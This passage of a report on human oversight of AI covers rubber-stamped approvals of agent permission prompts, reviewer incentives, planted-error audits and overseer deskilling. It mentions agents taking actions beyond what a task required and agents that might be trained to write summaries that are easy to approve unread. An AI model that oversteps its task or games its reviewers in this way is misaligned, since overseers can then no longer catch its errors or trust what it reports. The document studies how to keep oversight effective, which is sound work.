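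These numbers come from a company that was arguing for fewer prompts, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The decline over a session could reflect tiredness as well as complacency, or a difference between people with long sessions and people with short ones. Even so, 13.6% is very low for a safeguard that depends entirely on someone reading a line of text.

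The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Rejecting a plan can mean wanting something else, so the two rates don't measure the same skill. But people evidently engage with plans, which come up less often than commands and are written in terms users care about.

Letting people set rules in advance doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. People who wrote their own rules blocked fewer of these seven than people who approved each action or relied on an automated reviewer. Salerno and colleagues report that the rule-writers chose "ask" for most rules, so the decisions came back to them as prompts. These participants then approved most of the excessive actions.

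Inattentive approval may also affect later systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who treat approvals as a sign of success could end up training agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without careful reading. They do not demonstrate this effect.

### When deferring is the right choice

People should sometimes defer to an AI that is better than they are, as the claims example shows. The reviewer catches 15 of the day's 20 wrong drafts but also flags 19 correct ones. If each flag reverses the AI's decision without a second look, the company ends up with 24 wrong decisions, the 5 that the reviewer missed and the 19 that they wrongly reversed. Without the reviewer, it would have had 20. If the same reviewer flagged only glaring cases, there would be 14 wrong decisions, so the review would be useful.

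If approving a wrong draft is as bad as overturning a correct one, the reviewer should override the AI only when the draft is more likely to be wrong than right. If it is k times as bad, the reviewer should override whenever the chance that the draft is wrong exceeds 1/(1+k), which is about 14% for k = 6. A reviewer who approves a draft despite a slight doubt may therefore be acting sensibly.

But this rule applies after the reviewer has looked at the draft, so it doesn't justify approving the draft without looking. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the AI's error rate unchanged, so the company gets nothing for the salary it pays. If reviewers' overrides do more harm than good even under decent working conditions, the company should stop the review or limit it to the cases where people do help. Collins draws this conclusion for simple prediction tasks like the one Dell'Acqua gave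 his recruiters.

Review is still worth having when the person knows something the AI doesn't, such as what a customer said on the phone. It can also help when the person is less capable than the AI overall, because many errors leave evidence in the record of the work. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some of that evidence might be plain to a person who read the record, although the study used an AI to find it and did not test human readers.

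Reviewers who defer to an AI also rely on its past accuracy, which may have changed. If an update raises the AI's error rate from 1% to 10%, a reviewer who has stopped checking has no way to notice. Skipping checks may also be rational for the reviewer but not for the company. In Dell'Acqua's model, the recruiter skips a check when the effort outweighs what the recruiter stands to gain, but most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the employer or the candidate. The way the employer pays for checking can bring the recruiter's incentives closer to its own.

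People are probably most inclined to defer when the AI's work is hardest for them to judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that the risk of inappropriate deference grows when evaluators believe a system knows more than they do. Even if they are right, they may be the only people able to stop its mistakes.

### Judging first, and other remedies

If seeing the AI's answer sways people, they can record their own before they see it. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment and note that it also leaves a record of what the person thought unaided. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways of slowing them down: making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing it only on request. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than simply showing them the AI's answer with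 an explanation, though people still sometimes followed it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

Judging a claim before seeing the AI's answer takes time, because the reviewer does the work that the AI was supposed to save. If each claim takes ten minutes to assess from scratch, 400 claims would take about 67 hours, while eight a day would take 80 minutes. At a 5% error rate, those eight a day would contain an average of two errors every five days, so the company shouldn't expect to catch many errors this way. But the reviewer would regularly compare an independent judgment with the AI's, which ordinary approval doesn't allow.

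Showing the AI's reasons is cheaper, but it can increase deference. Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues add that people rarely examine explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong too. However, in maze-solving experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less when the explanation made the answer much easier to check (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). A link to the exact policy clause is therefore likely to help the claims reviewer more than a well-written justification.

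Feedback gives reviewers the information they lack about their past misses. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three. They then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. Practice may explain part of the gain, and their confidence matched their results no better than before. To provide such feedback in the claims office, someone would have to recheck a sample of approved drafts and show the reviewer any errors they had missed.

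Another option is to ask people less often and let software check routine requests. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and adding the testers' reviews would have stopped only six more. But users of commercial agents may have little or no control over such a check, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

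An automated check can strengthen or weaken the person's attention, depending on which requests still reach them. If it passes on only the suspicious ones, a larger share of what the person sees deserves rejection, so they have more reason to read each one. If it blocks the dangerous requests without showing them to the person and still asks about all the others, the person sees an even longer run of harmless requests and has even less reason to read the next one.

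## Paying for careful checking when errors are rare

The insurance company can't pay its reviewer directly for careful checking because it sees only that the reviewer opened a file and clicked "approve". It could instead pay a bonus for every final decision that proves correct, but when the AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 99% of the possible bonus. As an AI becomes more reliable, it therefore costs more to keep a person checking it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

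According to a summary of the research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager might delay the better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Managers might do any of these even when a careful reviewer working with the better AI would serve the organization best.

### What a bonus for correct decisions buys

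Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem is a general one, and a simple version of their model shows where it comes from. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of catching an error if the draft contains one. Effort costs the reviewer e²/2 per draft, in units of money, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. The company pays R for every draft whose final version is correct. The final version is wrong only if the AI made an error and the reviewer missed it, which happens with probability p(1 − e). The reviewer's expected gain per draft is therefore

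R[1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

More effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at a rate of Rp and the cost of effort at a rate of e. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5, at which the reviewer catches half the errors, the company has to set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate (p) | Bonus per correct decision (R) | Average pay per draft at effort 0.5 | Average pay per draft for approving everything unread |
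|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 9.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, a reviewer who makes the effort earns only 0.25 more per draft than one who reads nothing, and the effort costs 0.125. The rest of the company's payment is for decisions the AI would have got right on its own.

A company that could fine its staff would avoid this expense. At p = 1%, a wage of 0.4 per draft and a fine of 50 for each wrong decision would give the reviewer the same reason to check. But one missed error would then cost the reviewer more than they earn on a hundred drafts, and few people would accept such a job. Yin and colleagues rule out negative payments. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, but the company can dismiss a reviewer only once.

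### More elaborate bonuses

Yin and colleagues show that every scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct decisions has the same problem, if the reviewer cares only about average pay. The expected payment must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the company wants. Rechecking a random tenth of the drafts and paying only for those doesn't help, because the AI is right on nearly all of them too.

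Paying by the batch is cheaper. If the company in the example pays only when all 100 drafts in a batch are correct, it must pay an average of about 0.5 per draft at p = 1%, instead of nearly 50. At p = 0.1%, though, it must pay about 5, and it has to recheck the whole batch to know whether to pay. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero. The lower bound they prove for these more general schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, much more slowly than 1/p itself.

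This result doesn't cover a bonus for each real error caught, because such a bonus depends on what the AI got wrong as well as on whether the final decision was right. At p = 1%, a bonus of 50 per catch again produces effort of 0.5, and the company pays only 0.25 per draft on average. But the company has to confirm every catch and know p to set the bonus. If the AI improves to 0.1%, the bonus must rise to 500, and a reviewer who handles 400 drafts a day will wait about five days between payments.

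AI can also raise the price of careful work by making passable work easier. In the model that Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, propose, a careful worker always succeeds and a worker who does the minimum succeeds with probability q. An employer who pays only for success must offer a wage of at least

(cost of careful work − cost of minimal work) / (1 − q)

Suppose careful work takes the worker 3 units of effort, minimal work takes 2, and minimal work succeeds 90% of the time. The wage must then be at least 10, in the same units, to make careful work worthwhile. If AI cuts the effort to 2.5 and 1, the required wage rises to 15 because the gap between careful and minimal work has widened from 1 to 1.5. The employer may instead redesign the job around passable work at low pay. In the model, this can leave both the worker and the firm worse off than without AI.

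### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company replaces the AI's output with a known mistake in a small random share ρ of drafts, and pays the reviewer a bonus b for each one corrected. The reviewer can't tell which drafts these are, so they have to check them all to earn the bonus. Extra effort now raises expected pay at a rate of ρb, and the reviewer stops at e = ρb. With 2% of drafts planted and a bonus of 25, effort is 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5, or 0.25 per draft, whatever the AI's error rate.

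For the claims reviewer, this means eight planted errors a day. At an effort of 0.5, the reviewer catches about four and earns 100 units for a day's effort that costs the reviewer 50. The company could plant errors in 10% of drafts and cut the bonus to 5 for the same expected cost, but the reviewer would then spend a tenth of the day on drafts that serve no customer.

A reviewer earns the bonus only by supplying the correct output, such as the right amount to pay. If a flag were enough, the reviewer could collect every bonus by flagging every draft. The model also assumes that reviewers never introduce errors into correct drafts, so a real scheme would have to count false alarms as well as errors caught. Yin and colleagues estimate that their method could cut the budget for one survey analysis by about 80%, but that calculation used simulated reviewers who behaved as the model predicts.

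### Threat image projection

Airports have planted fake threats in X-ray images of baggage for more than twenty years. Software merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. Many countries require airports to use this technique, called threat image projection.

The main measure is a screener's hit rate on the projected threats. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average of 88% at one European airport, and earlier studies reported about 80% to 90%. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. In the United States, screeners can be sent for remedial training if their monthly score falls short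 of a secret government target, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the audit office of the US Congress.

A screener who scores well on projected threats may still miss a real bomb. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and the screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or float at odd angles. Others were in places no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it appeared inside a bag. Because unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real ones. The hit rate is more useful for comparing screeners, since those who score well on projected threats also do better on certification tests.

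It is harder to establish whether the projections make screeners better at finding real threats. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which airports that adopted the system had higher detection rates than those that had not, but note that its performance data are classified. They tested the idea in four laboratory experiments in which students searched for rare target letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with hardly any false alarms.

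The students earned course credit, with no bonus for catches, so planting targets seems to help even without a financial incentive. Becker and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to planted targets making targets seem more common, which counteracts the tendency to miss rare things. Telling people whether they had found a planted target improved performance but wasn't essential. But the experiments used many planted targets. In three of the four, one trial in four contained a planted target, which raised the share of trials with any target from 20% to 40%. If an AI makes errors in 1% of claims drafts, planting errors in another 2% would raise the share of wrong drafts only to about 3%, and the experiments don't show whether that is enough to help.

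The benefit also depended on which targets the researchers planted. When they planted only one of the two letters people were searching for, people got no better at finding the other. A claims reviewer who sees only planted arithmetic errors may get better at catching those errors but not at noticing an invented policy clause.

### The cost of a realistic error

A company can plant errors by altering correct AI output, for instance by adding a zero to a payment. This is easy to do in bulk, but the result has to resemble a mistake the AI would make. It can also reuse drafts that the AI got wrong and somebody later corrected. These errors are realistic because the AI made them, but the supply is limited, and the AI may make different mistakes after an update. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of error.

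Suppose a specialist needs 15 minutes to write a convincing error and record the right answer. Writing eight errors a day for one reviewer would take two hours, a quarter of the working day. If 20 reviewers saw the same errors, the time would fall to six minutes per reviewer, but they might warn one another.

Airports can plant threats safely because the gun exists only on the screen. A planted error in a claim could end up in a letter to a customer, so the software has to restore the correct draft whatever the reviewer decides. The company also has to keep planted errors out of its accuracy statistics and any data it uses to train the AI. If an overseer watches decisions go out live, the software would have to hold back each planted one without the overseer noticing.

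Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors. They could then earn the bonus while checking nothing else, and the company would believe they were doing well. Riz à Porta and colleagues raise this as a security risk at airports, where screeners might look for the software's artifacts instead of for weapons. One remedy is to build the whole image in advance and inspect it for flaws, but this works only where screeners can't see that the bag on the belt is a different one. The claims reviewer sees only the file, so the company could write and check an entire fictional claim.

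Planted errors are of little use if nobody collects the results. GAO found that US airports had failed to send complete threat image projection scores to the national database in every year it examined, because software was incompatible and scores did not upload automatically. This limited the government's ability to use the scores for training, though the government has since fixed the problem. Staff at eight of ten US airports also said it was sometimes hard to cover the checkpoints and still complete the required training.

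Reviewers who feel that their employer is trying to trick them may trust it less, especially if a low score counts against them. There is little direct evidence on this, but in the research that Becker and colleagues cite, baggage screeners who knew about the system said that projected threats made their work more engaging. A company has good reason to be equally open, because a bonus can motivate only people who know about it. The company can announce how often it plants errors and how much it pays for each one caught without revealing which drafts contain them.

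### Do reviewers respond to pay?

In these models, reviewers check only as much as their pay makes worthwhile. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to different bonuses. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, participants could accept an AI's answer or work it out themselves.

Participants without a bonus earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Those with a flat bonus earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus another 3 if they had chosen to work it out. Those with a targeted bonus also earned 3 pence, plus another 6 if they had worked out the answer for a photograph where the AI had low confidence. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

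| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to work it out, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct on photographs where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Pay changed what people did, but not always in the way the employer would want. With the flat bonus, many participants clicked the button to work out the answer and then submitted the AI's answer. Some of them must have agreed with it, but others said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus directed effort where it was more useful, although participants found the task more demanding and got through fewer photographs.

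The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report that the overall differences are statistically significant, using a method that gives some participants more weight than others. But each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 could easily differ by that much by chance. The gain on photographs where people usually beat the AI is larger, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but still uncertain.

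Many people check carefully because they take pride in their work or worry about whoever would suffer from a mistake. In the example, a reviewer who values careful work for its own sake already makes some of the effort without a bonus, so the bonus needs to motivate only the rest. But if the satisfaction comes from catching errors, it fades as errors become rare, just as the incentive from a bonus for correct decisions does.

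The Wharton summary says that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. Dell'Acqua's experiment supports this view, since experienced recruiters with a financial incentive to choose well still spent less time on each résumé when they had the better AI. But the English mammogram readers described earlier kept detecting rare cancers through long sessions, perhaps partly because they knew what a miss could mean for a patient. Norms may therefore work better where the harm is vivid and the profession is strong, and less well for someone like a claims reviewer who never hears from the customers.

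The model also assumes that reviewers know the AI's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows in a separate model that people who overestimate an AI cut their effort too far, so a more capable AI can make the joint result worse. In the claims example, a reviewer who is paid 50 per correct decision and believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is 1% makes an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With planted errors, this mistaken belief does no harm because the bonus depends on the planting rate, which the company can announce.

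A single bonus also will not suit every worker. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) find in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that small differences in how well workers can check an AI's output may produce abrupt differences in behavior. It can be rational for one worker to delegate to the AI and verify the result, and for another who is only slightly worse at checking to delegate and verify nothing. A manager who sets the bonus by watching the stronger worker may get no checking from the weaker one.

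Bonuses are also hard to fit into a fixed-salary job, as Holstein and colleagues point out. For most salaried reviewers, the incentive would have to come from appraisals, promotion or job security. These are slower and vaguer than a payment for each error caught, and no experiment described here tested them.

### Choosing an AI by how it fails

An employer could also make checking cheaper by choosing an AI that makes more mistakes. *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes a "sweet spot" in which an AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep its human coworkers alert. In the claims example, this seems a bad choice. Suppose the company pays 10 per correct decision. With an AI that gets 1% of drafts wrong, the reviewer's effort is 0.1, and 0.9% of final decisions are wrong. With an AI that gets 5% wrong, effort rises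 to 0.5, but 2.5% of final decisions are wrong. The worse AI produces better final decisions than the 1% AI only if it gets more than 9% of drafts wrong, and by then the reviewer is checking almost everything as carefully as possible.

Bastani and Cachon's research supports a more promising idea, which is to prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI makes four errors a day in 400 drafts. If any draft could contain an error, the company has to pay for checks on all of them. At an effort of 0.5, this costs 19,900 units a day with a bonus for correct decisions, or 100 with planted errors. If all four errors instead fall among 40 recognizable drafts, such as claims from abroad, the error rate among those drafts is 10%. Checking only those drafts costs 190 units a day with a bonus of 5 per correct decision, or 10 with planted errors. The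 reviewer catches two errors a day on average either way. With only 40 drafts in an eight-hour day, the reviewer also has 12 minutes for each instead of 72 seconds.

The targeted bonus in Holstein and colleagues' experiment relied on the same principle, using the AI's confidence to show people where to make an effort. This works only if the AI's confidence matches how often it is right, which varies between systems and kinds of task. The company also has to be sure that the other 360 drafts are safe, because nobody is checking them. An update to the AI could move errors into that group without changing the overall error rate, so the company would still have to recheck a random sample of it.

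## Training and practice that keep an overseer competent

A bonus can persuade the claims reviewer to check a draft carefully, but this only helps if the reviewer can recognize a wrong draft. That depends on unaided skill, meaning how well a person does or judges the task without the AI. Bainbridge expected operators to lose this skill once a machine did the routine work. An employer deciding how much practice to pay for needs to know whether this happens and how quickly.

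### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centers in Poland introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They then used the system or left it off depending on the date of the colonoscopy, so the same doctors still did some without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the system was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

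All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. On days when they used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was better than their unaided rate at the time but no better than their unaided rate before the AI arrived. If doctors do become worse at working without AI once they have started using it, trials that compare days with and without AI overstate what the AI adds.

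The detection rates of 28.4% and 22.4% depend both on how well the doctors looked and on how many of their patients had an adenoma, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period. The mix of patients may well have changed, because Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the second period, and the centers took more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The drop remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, but the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients. Detection rates also fell most at the centers where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates had been partly luck.

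Other researchers soon raised such doubts. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, season and the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the decline. In reactions collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone caused it. Bauer (2026) reports in *The Institutional Window* that the article reporting the decline now carries a corrigendum adding the reason for the examination to its description of the methods. The original description omitted this factor, although it appeared in the table of results.

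Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, accept the finding but interpret it differently. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practice spotting less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

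One such trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and then to 36.3%, but the researchers found no clear lasting improvement once they allowed for which doctors did the examinations. A moderate loss is still possible, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found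 no decline in unaided detection, in 4,712 colonoscopies at one center over three years.

The Polish result is therefore weak evidence that experts lose skill within months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. Doctors who tried less hard because they knew the AI would soon be back would produce the same result even if their skill were intact, and more training would not help.

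### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), by the economist Li Gan and the AI safety researcher Eric Gan, summarizes several studies of pilots. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that those who rely on automation retain manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, such as working out where the aircraft is. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flight experience or the time since flight school. An earlier study by Matt Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying.

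These studies were observational, so they can't rule out that pilots who fly well by hand choose to do it more often. But a 1998 review of research on skill loss by Winfred Arthur and colleagues supports Casner's result. It found that people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones. This is discouraging for the claims office, because checking a claim has no physical part. If assessors are like pilots, an assessor's practice in the last month may protect the company more than ten years of experience.

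### People who never learned

New recruits have no old skill to lose, but they may not acquire any if they rely on AI. In a 2026 experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers learned to use a new software library, some of them with AI assistance. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that those who relied on the AI gained little speed on average and ended up worse at reading and debugging code by themselves. The results varied with how people used the AI. The experiment measured learning, so it can't show how fast an experienced programmer's skill decays.

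Singh and colleagues also describe a study of high-school students by Hamsa Bastani and others. Students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once they lost the tutor they scored below classmates who had never had one. A manager who judged recruits by the work they produce with AI would have picked the group that did worse without it.

Some employers and hospitals try to prevent this by controlling when people get the AI, such as by requiring a minimum number of unaided cases first or giving access in stages. The oil company Shell has early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. In the claims office, a recruit might decide several hundred claims with an experienced assessor before seeing any AI draft. The evidence for doing this with recruits is better than the evidence that experts need to constantly refresh their skills, because the two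 experiments compared people with and without AI, and most studies of experts could not.

### What practice costs, and how much a worker needs

Practice is expensive when the AI does the job better than the person practicing. Singh and colleagues model an employer who faces this cost. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job alone. A failure here is an outage or a case the AI can't handle, so π differs from the error rate p, which counts wrong drafts that look finished. When the AI works, it gets a share α of tasks right, and the worker alone gets a smaller share s. The employer chooses h, the share of the work that goes through the worker even though the AI could do it. The expected share of correct work is

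(1 − π)[α − δh(α − s)] + πs

where δ measures how far the worker's involvement pulls the result down towards the worker's own level. Suppose the AI gets 95% of claims right when it works, the worker gets 85% right, the AI fails 10% of the time and δ is 0.5. If the employer leaves everything to the AI, 94% of claims come out right. If everything goes through the worker, 89.5% do. The employer gives up 4.5 correct claims in every hundred now in exchange for a more skilled worker later.

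In the model, the worker loses skill on the work left to the AI, at a rate of γ(1 − h). The worker gains skill by being involved when the AI fails, at a rate of φπh. Both rates shrink in the same proportion as the worker gets closer to the AI's level, so that factor cancels out. Skill holds steady when gain equals loss:

φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives h = γ/(φπ + γ)

The less often the AI fails, the more of the work the worker has to be involved in. If φ is ten times γ, the worker needs to be involved in half of the work when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% of it when the AI fails 1% of the time.

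In the model, a company that expects fewer failures has less need for a worker skilled enough to take over, so it pays for less practice even though the worker needs more. Workers can also take their skills to a competitor, which makes the company invest even less if they care little about what a job teaches them. If they care a lot, the company may offer practice to attract good people, as other companies use pay.

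Singh and colleagues assume that a worker who is at least as good as the AI never loses skill, which limits how far their work applies to overseers. Employers would most like to have such workers as overseers, and the research on pilots gives no reason to think that experts are exempt from skill loss.

### Do people learn only from failures?

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, uses the formula to calculate that software developers would have to stay involved in 75% of cases and radiologists in 92%. A hospital that had to keep the AI out of nine scans in ten would have little reason to buy it. Bauer chose the rates of learning and loss by judgment, and for radiologists relied partly on the disputed Polish study.

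The formula also assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. That seems too strict, since a radiologist who carefully reads a normal scan and agrees with the AI has still read a scan. Bauer therefore tests what happens if checking a correct output teaches a fraction κ of what handling a failure does. The average gain per case rises from φπ to φ[π + κ(1 − π)], and the share needed to hold skill steady becomes

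h = γ/(φ[π + κ(1 − π)] + γ)

The table shows this share when φ is ten times γ.

| AI's failure rate (π) | Correct cases teach nothing (κ = 0) | A tenth as much as failures (κ = 0.1) | Half as much (κ = 0.5) | Just as much (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

The worker still needs more practice as the AI improves, unless they learn exactly as much from correct cases as from failures. But the increase soon becomes small. If they learn even a tenth as much from correct cases, the share levels off at about half instead of rising towards 100%. With κ at 0.5, Bauer's figure for radiologists drops from 92% to 67%.

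Bauer thinks κ is close to zero because the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions. But that experiment measured whether they believed the AI at the time, not what they learned. The employer can probably influence κ as well. A reviewer who writes down an amount before seeing the AI's figure, and later hears which was right, should learn more from a correct draft than one who clicks "approve". If so, the company can get by with fewer practice cases, because reviewers learn more from each one.

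### Better checkers and weaker reserves

Many organizations give their reviewers a second automated system that looks for errors in the first one's work. Gan and Gan ask what a good checker of this kind does to the people who work beside it. In their model, the person and the checker supply separate evidence about whether an output is wrong. Separate evidence adds up in units of d′ squared:

d′² = what an untrained person would notice + the reviewer's skill + the checker's contribution

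Skill fades without practice or training, and both cost money. The organization pays for the amount of practice and training that minimizes their cost plus the cost of missed errors. The table shows simulated results for three organizations that differ only in their checkers, after each checker has worked for a long time. All three checkers mistakenly flag 5% of correct outputs.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
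|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from simple sums in a model, not from any real organization. With the least informative checker, the untrained person's share is 0.25, the reviewers' skill adds 5.12 and the checker adds 2.25. When the checker fails, 5.37 remains, which gives a d′ of 2.32, the same as the claims reviewer's in the original example. With the most informative checker, these three figures are 0.25, 0.48 and 16. When that checker fails, only 0.73 remains, which gives a d′ of 0.85.

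The organization in the bottom row stops paying for practice even though the model makes it bear the full harm from every missed error. While the checker is working, it catches almost everything, so extra skill prevents very few errors. Over a long run of good and bad periods, this organization misses fewer errors than the one with the least informative checker (8.8% against 15.0%), but during interruptions it misses more (41.3% against 23.0%). The averages also assume that errors are no more common when the checker is down, which is false if the same software update disables the checker and introduces the errors.

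An organization can set a minimum level of skill for its reviewers and give them enough practice to stay above it. In the simulation, keeping reviewers able to catch at least half of all errors during any interruption adds nothing to total costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the strongest. Even then, the organization with the strongest checker pays less than half as much as the one with the weakest, so it makes sense to buy the better checker and spend some of the savings on practice. Reviewers can also flag more outputs while the checker is down. Accepting false alarms on 20% of correct outputs instead of 5% raises detection in the bottom row from 21.5% to 50.6%, although in the claims office this would mean reopening 76 correct drafts a day instead of 19.

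The result holds only if the checker and the person do the same job. If a good checker instead helps skilled people use their expertise, for example by pointing to a suspicious clause that only an expert can interpret, better checking could make skill more valuable. The organization would then have reason to keep more of it.

### Why retraining comes too late

Gan and Gan work out why retraining reviewers only after the checker fails leaves a gap. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have any effect. The company then has to get through the present period and the next three with the skill its reviewers already have. If it needs a skill level of 1 and starts at exactly 1, the level falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To still have 1 in the fourth period, it must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

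In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods, the starting stock has to be 1/q^(L−1) times the requirement. The rates in the example are hypothetical, but the same calculation works for the claims office. Suppose its reviewers must always catch at least 75% of errors, with 5% false alarms, while new people train. At the same rate of loss and delay, they would have to be catching about 85% on the day the checker fails, because a team that only just meets its target that day will miss it the next period.

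Training already under way reduces the reserve a company needs, because trainees gain some skill during the interruption. The reserve can also be smaller if reviewers get back into practice during that time by doing the work by hand. A company that can safely stop paying claims for a week may need hardly any reserve.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation make part of this decision themselves. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for reactor operators. A licensed operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every licensed operator also takes an operating test once a year and practices specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

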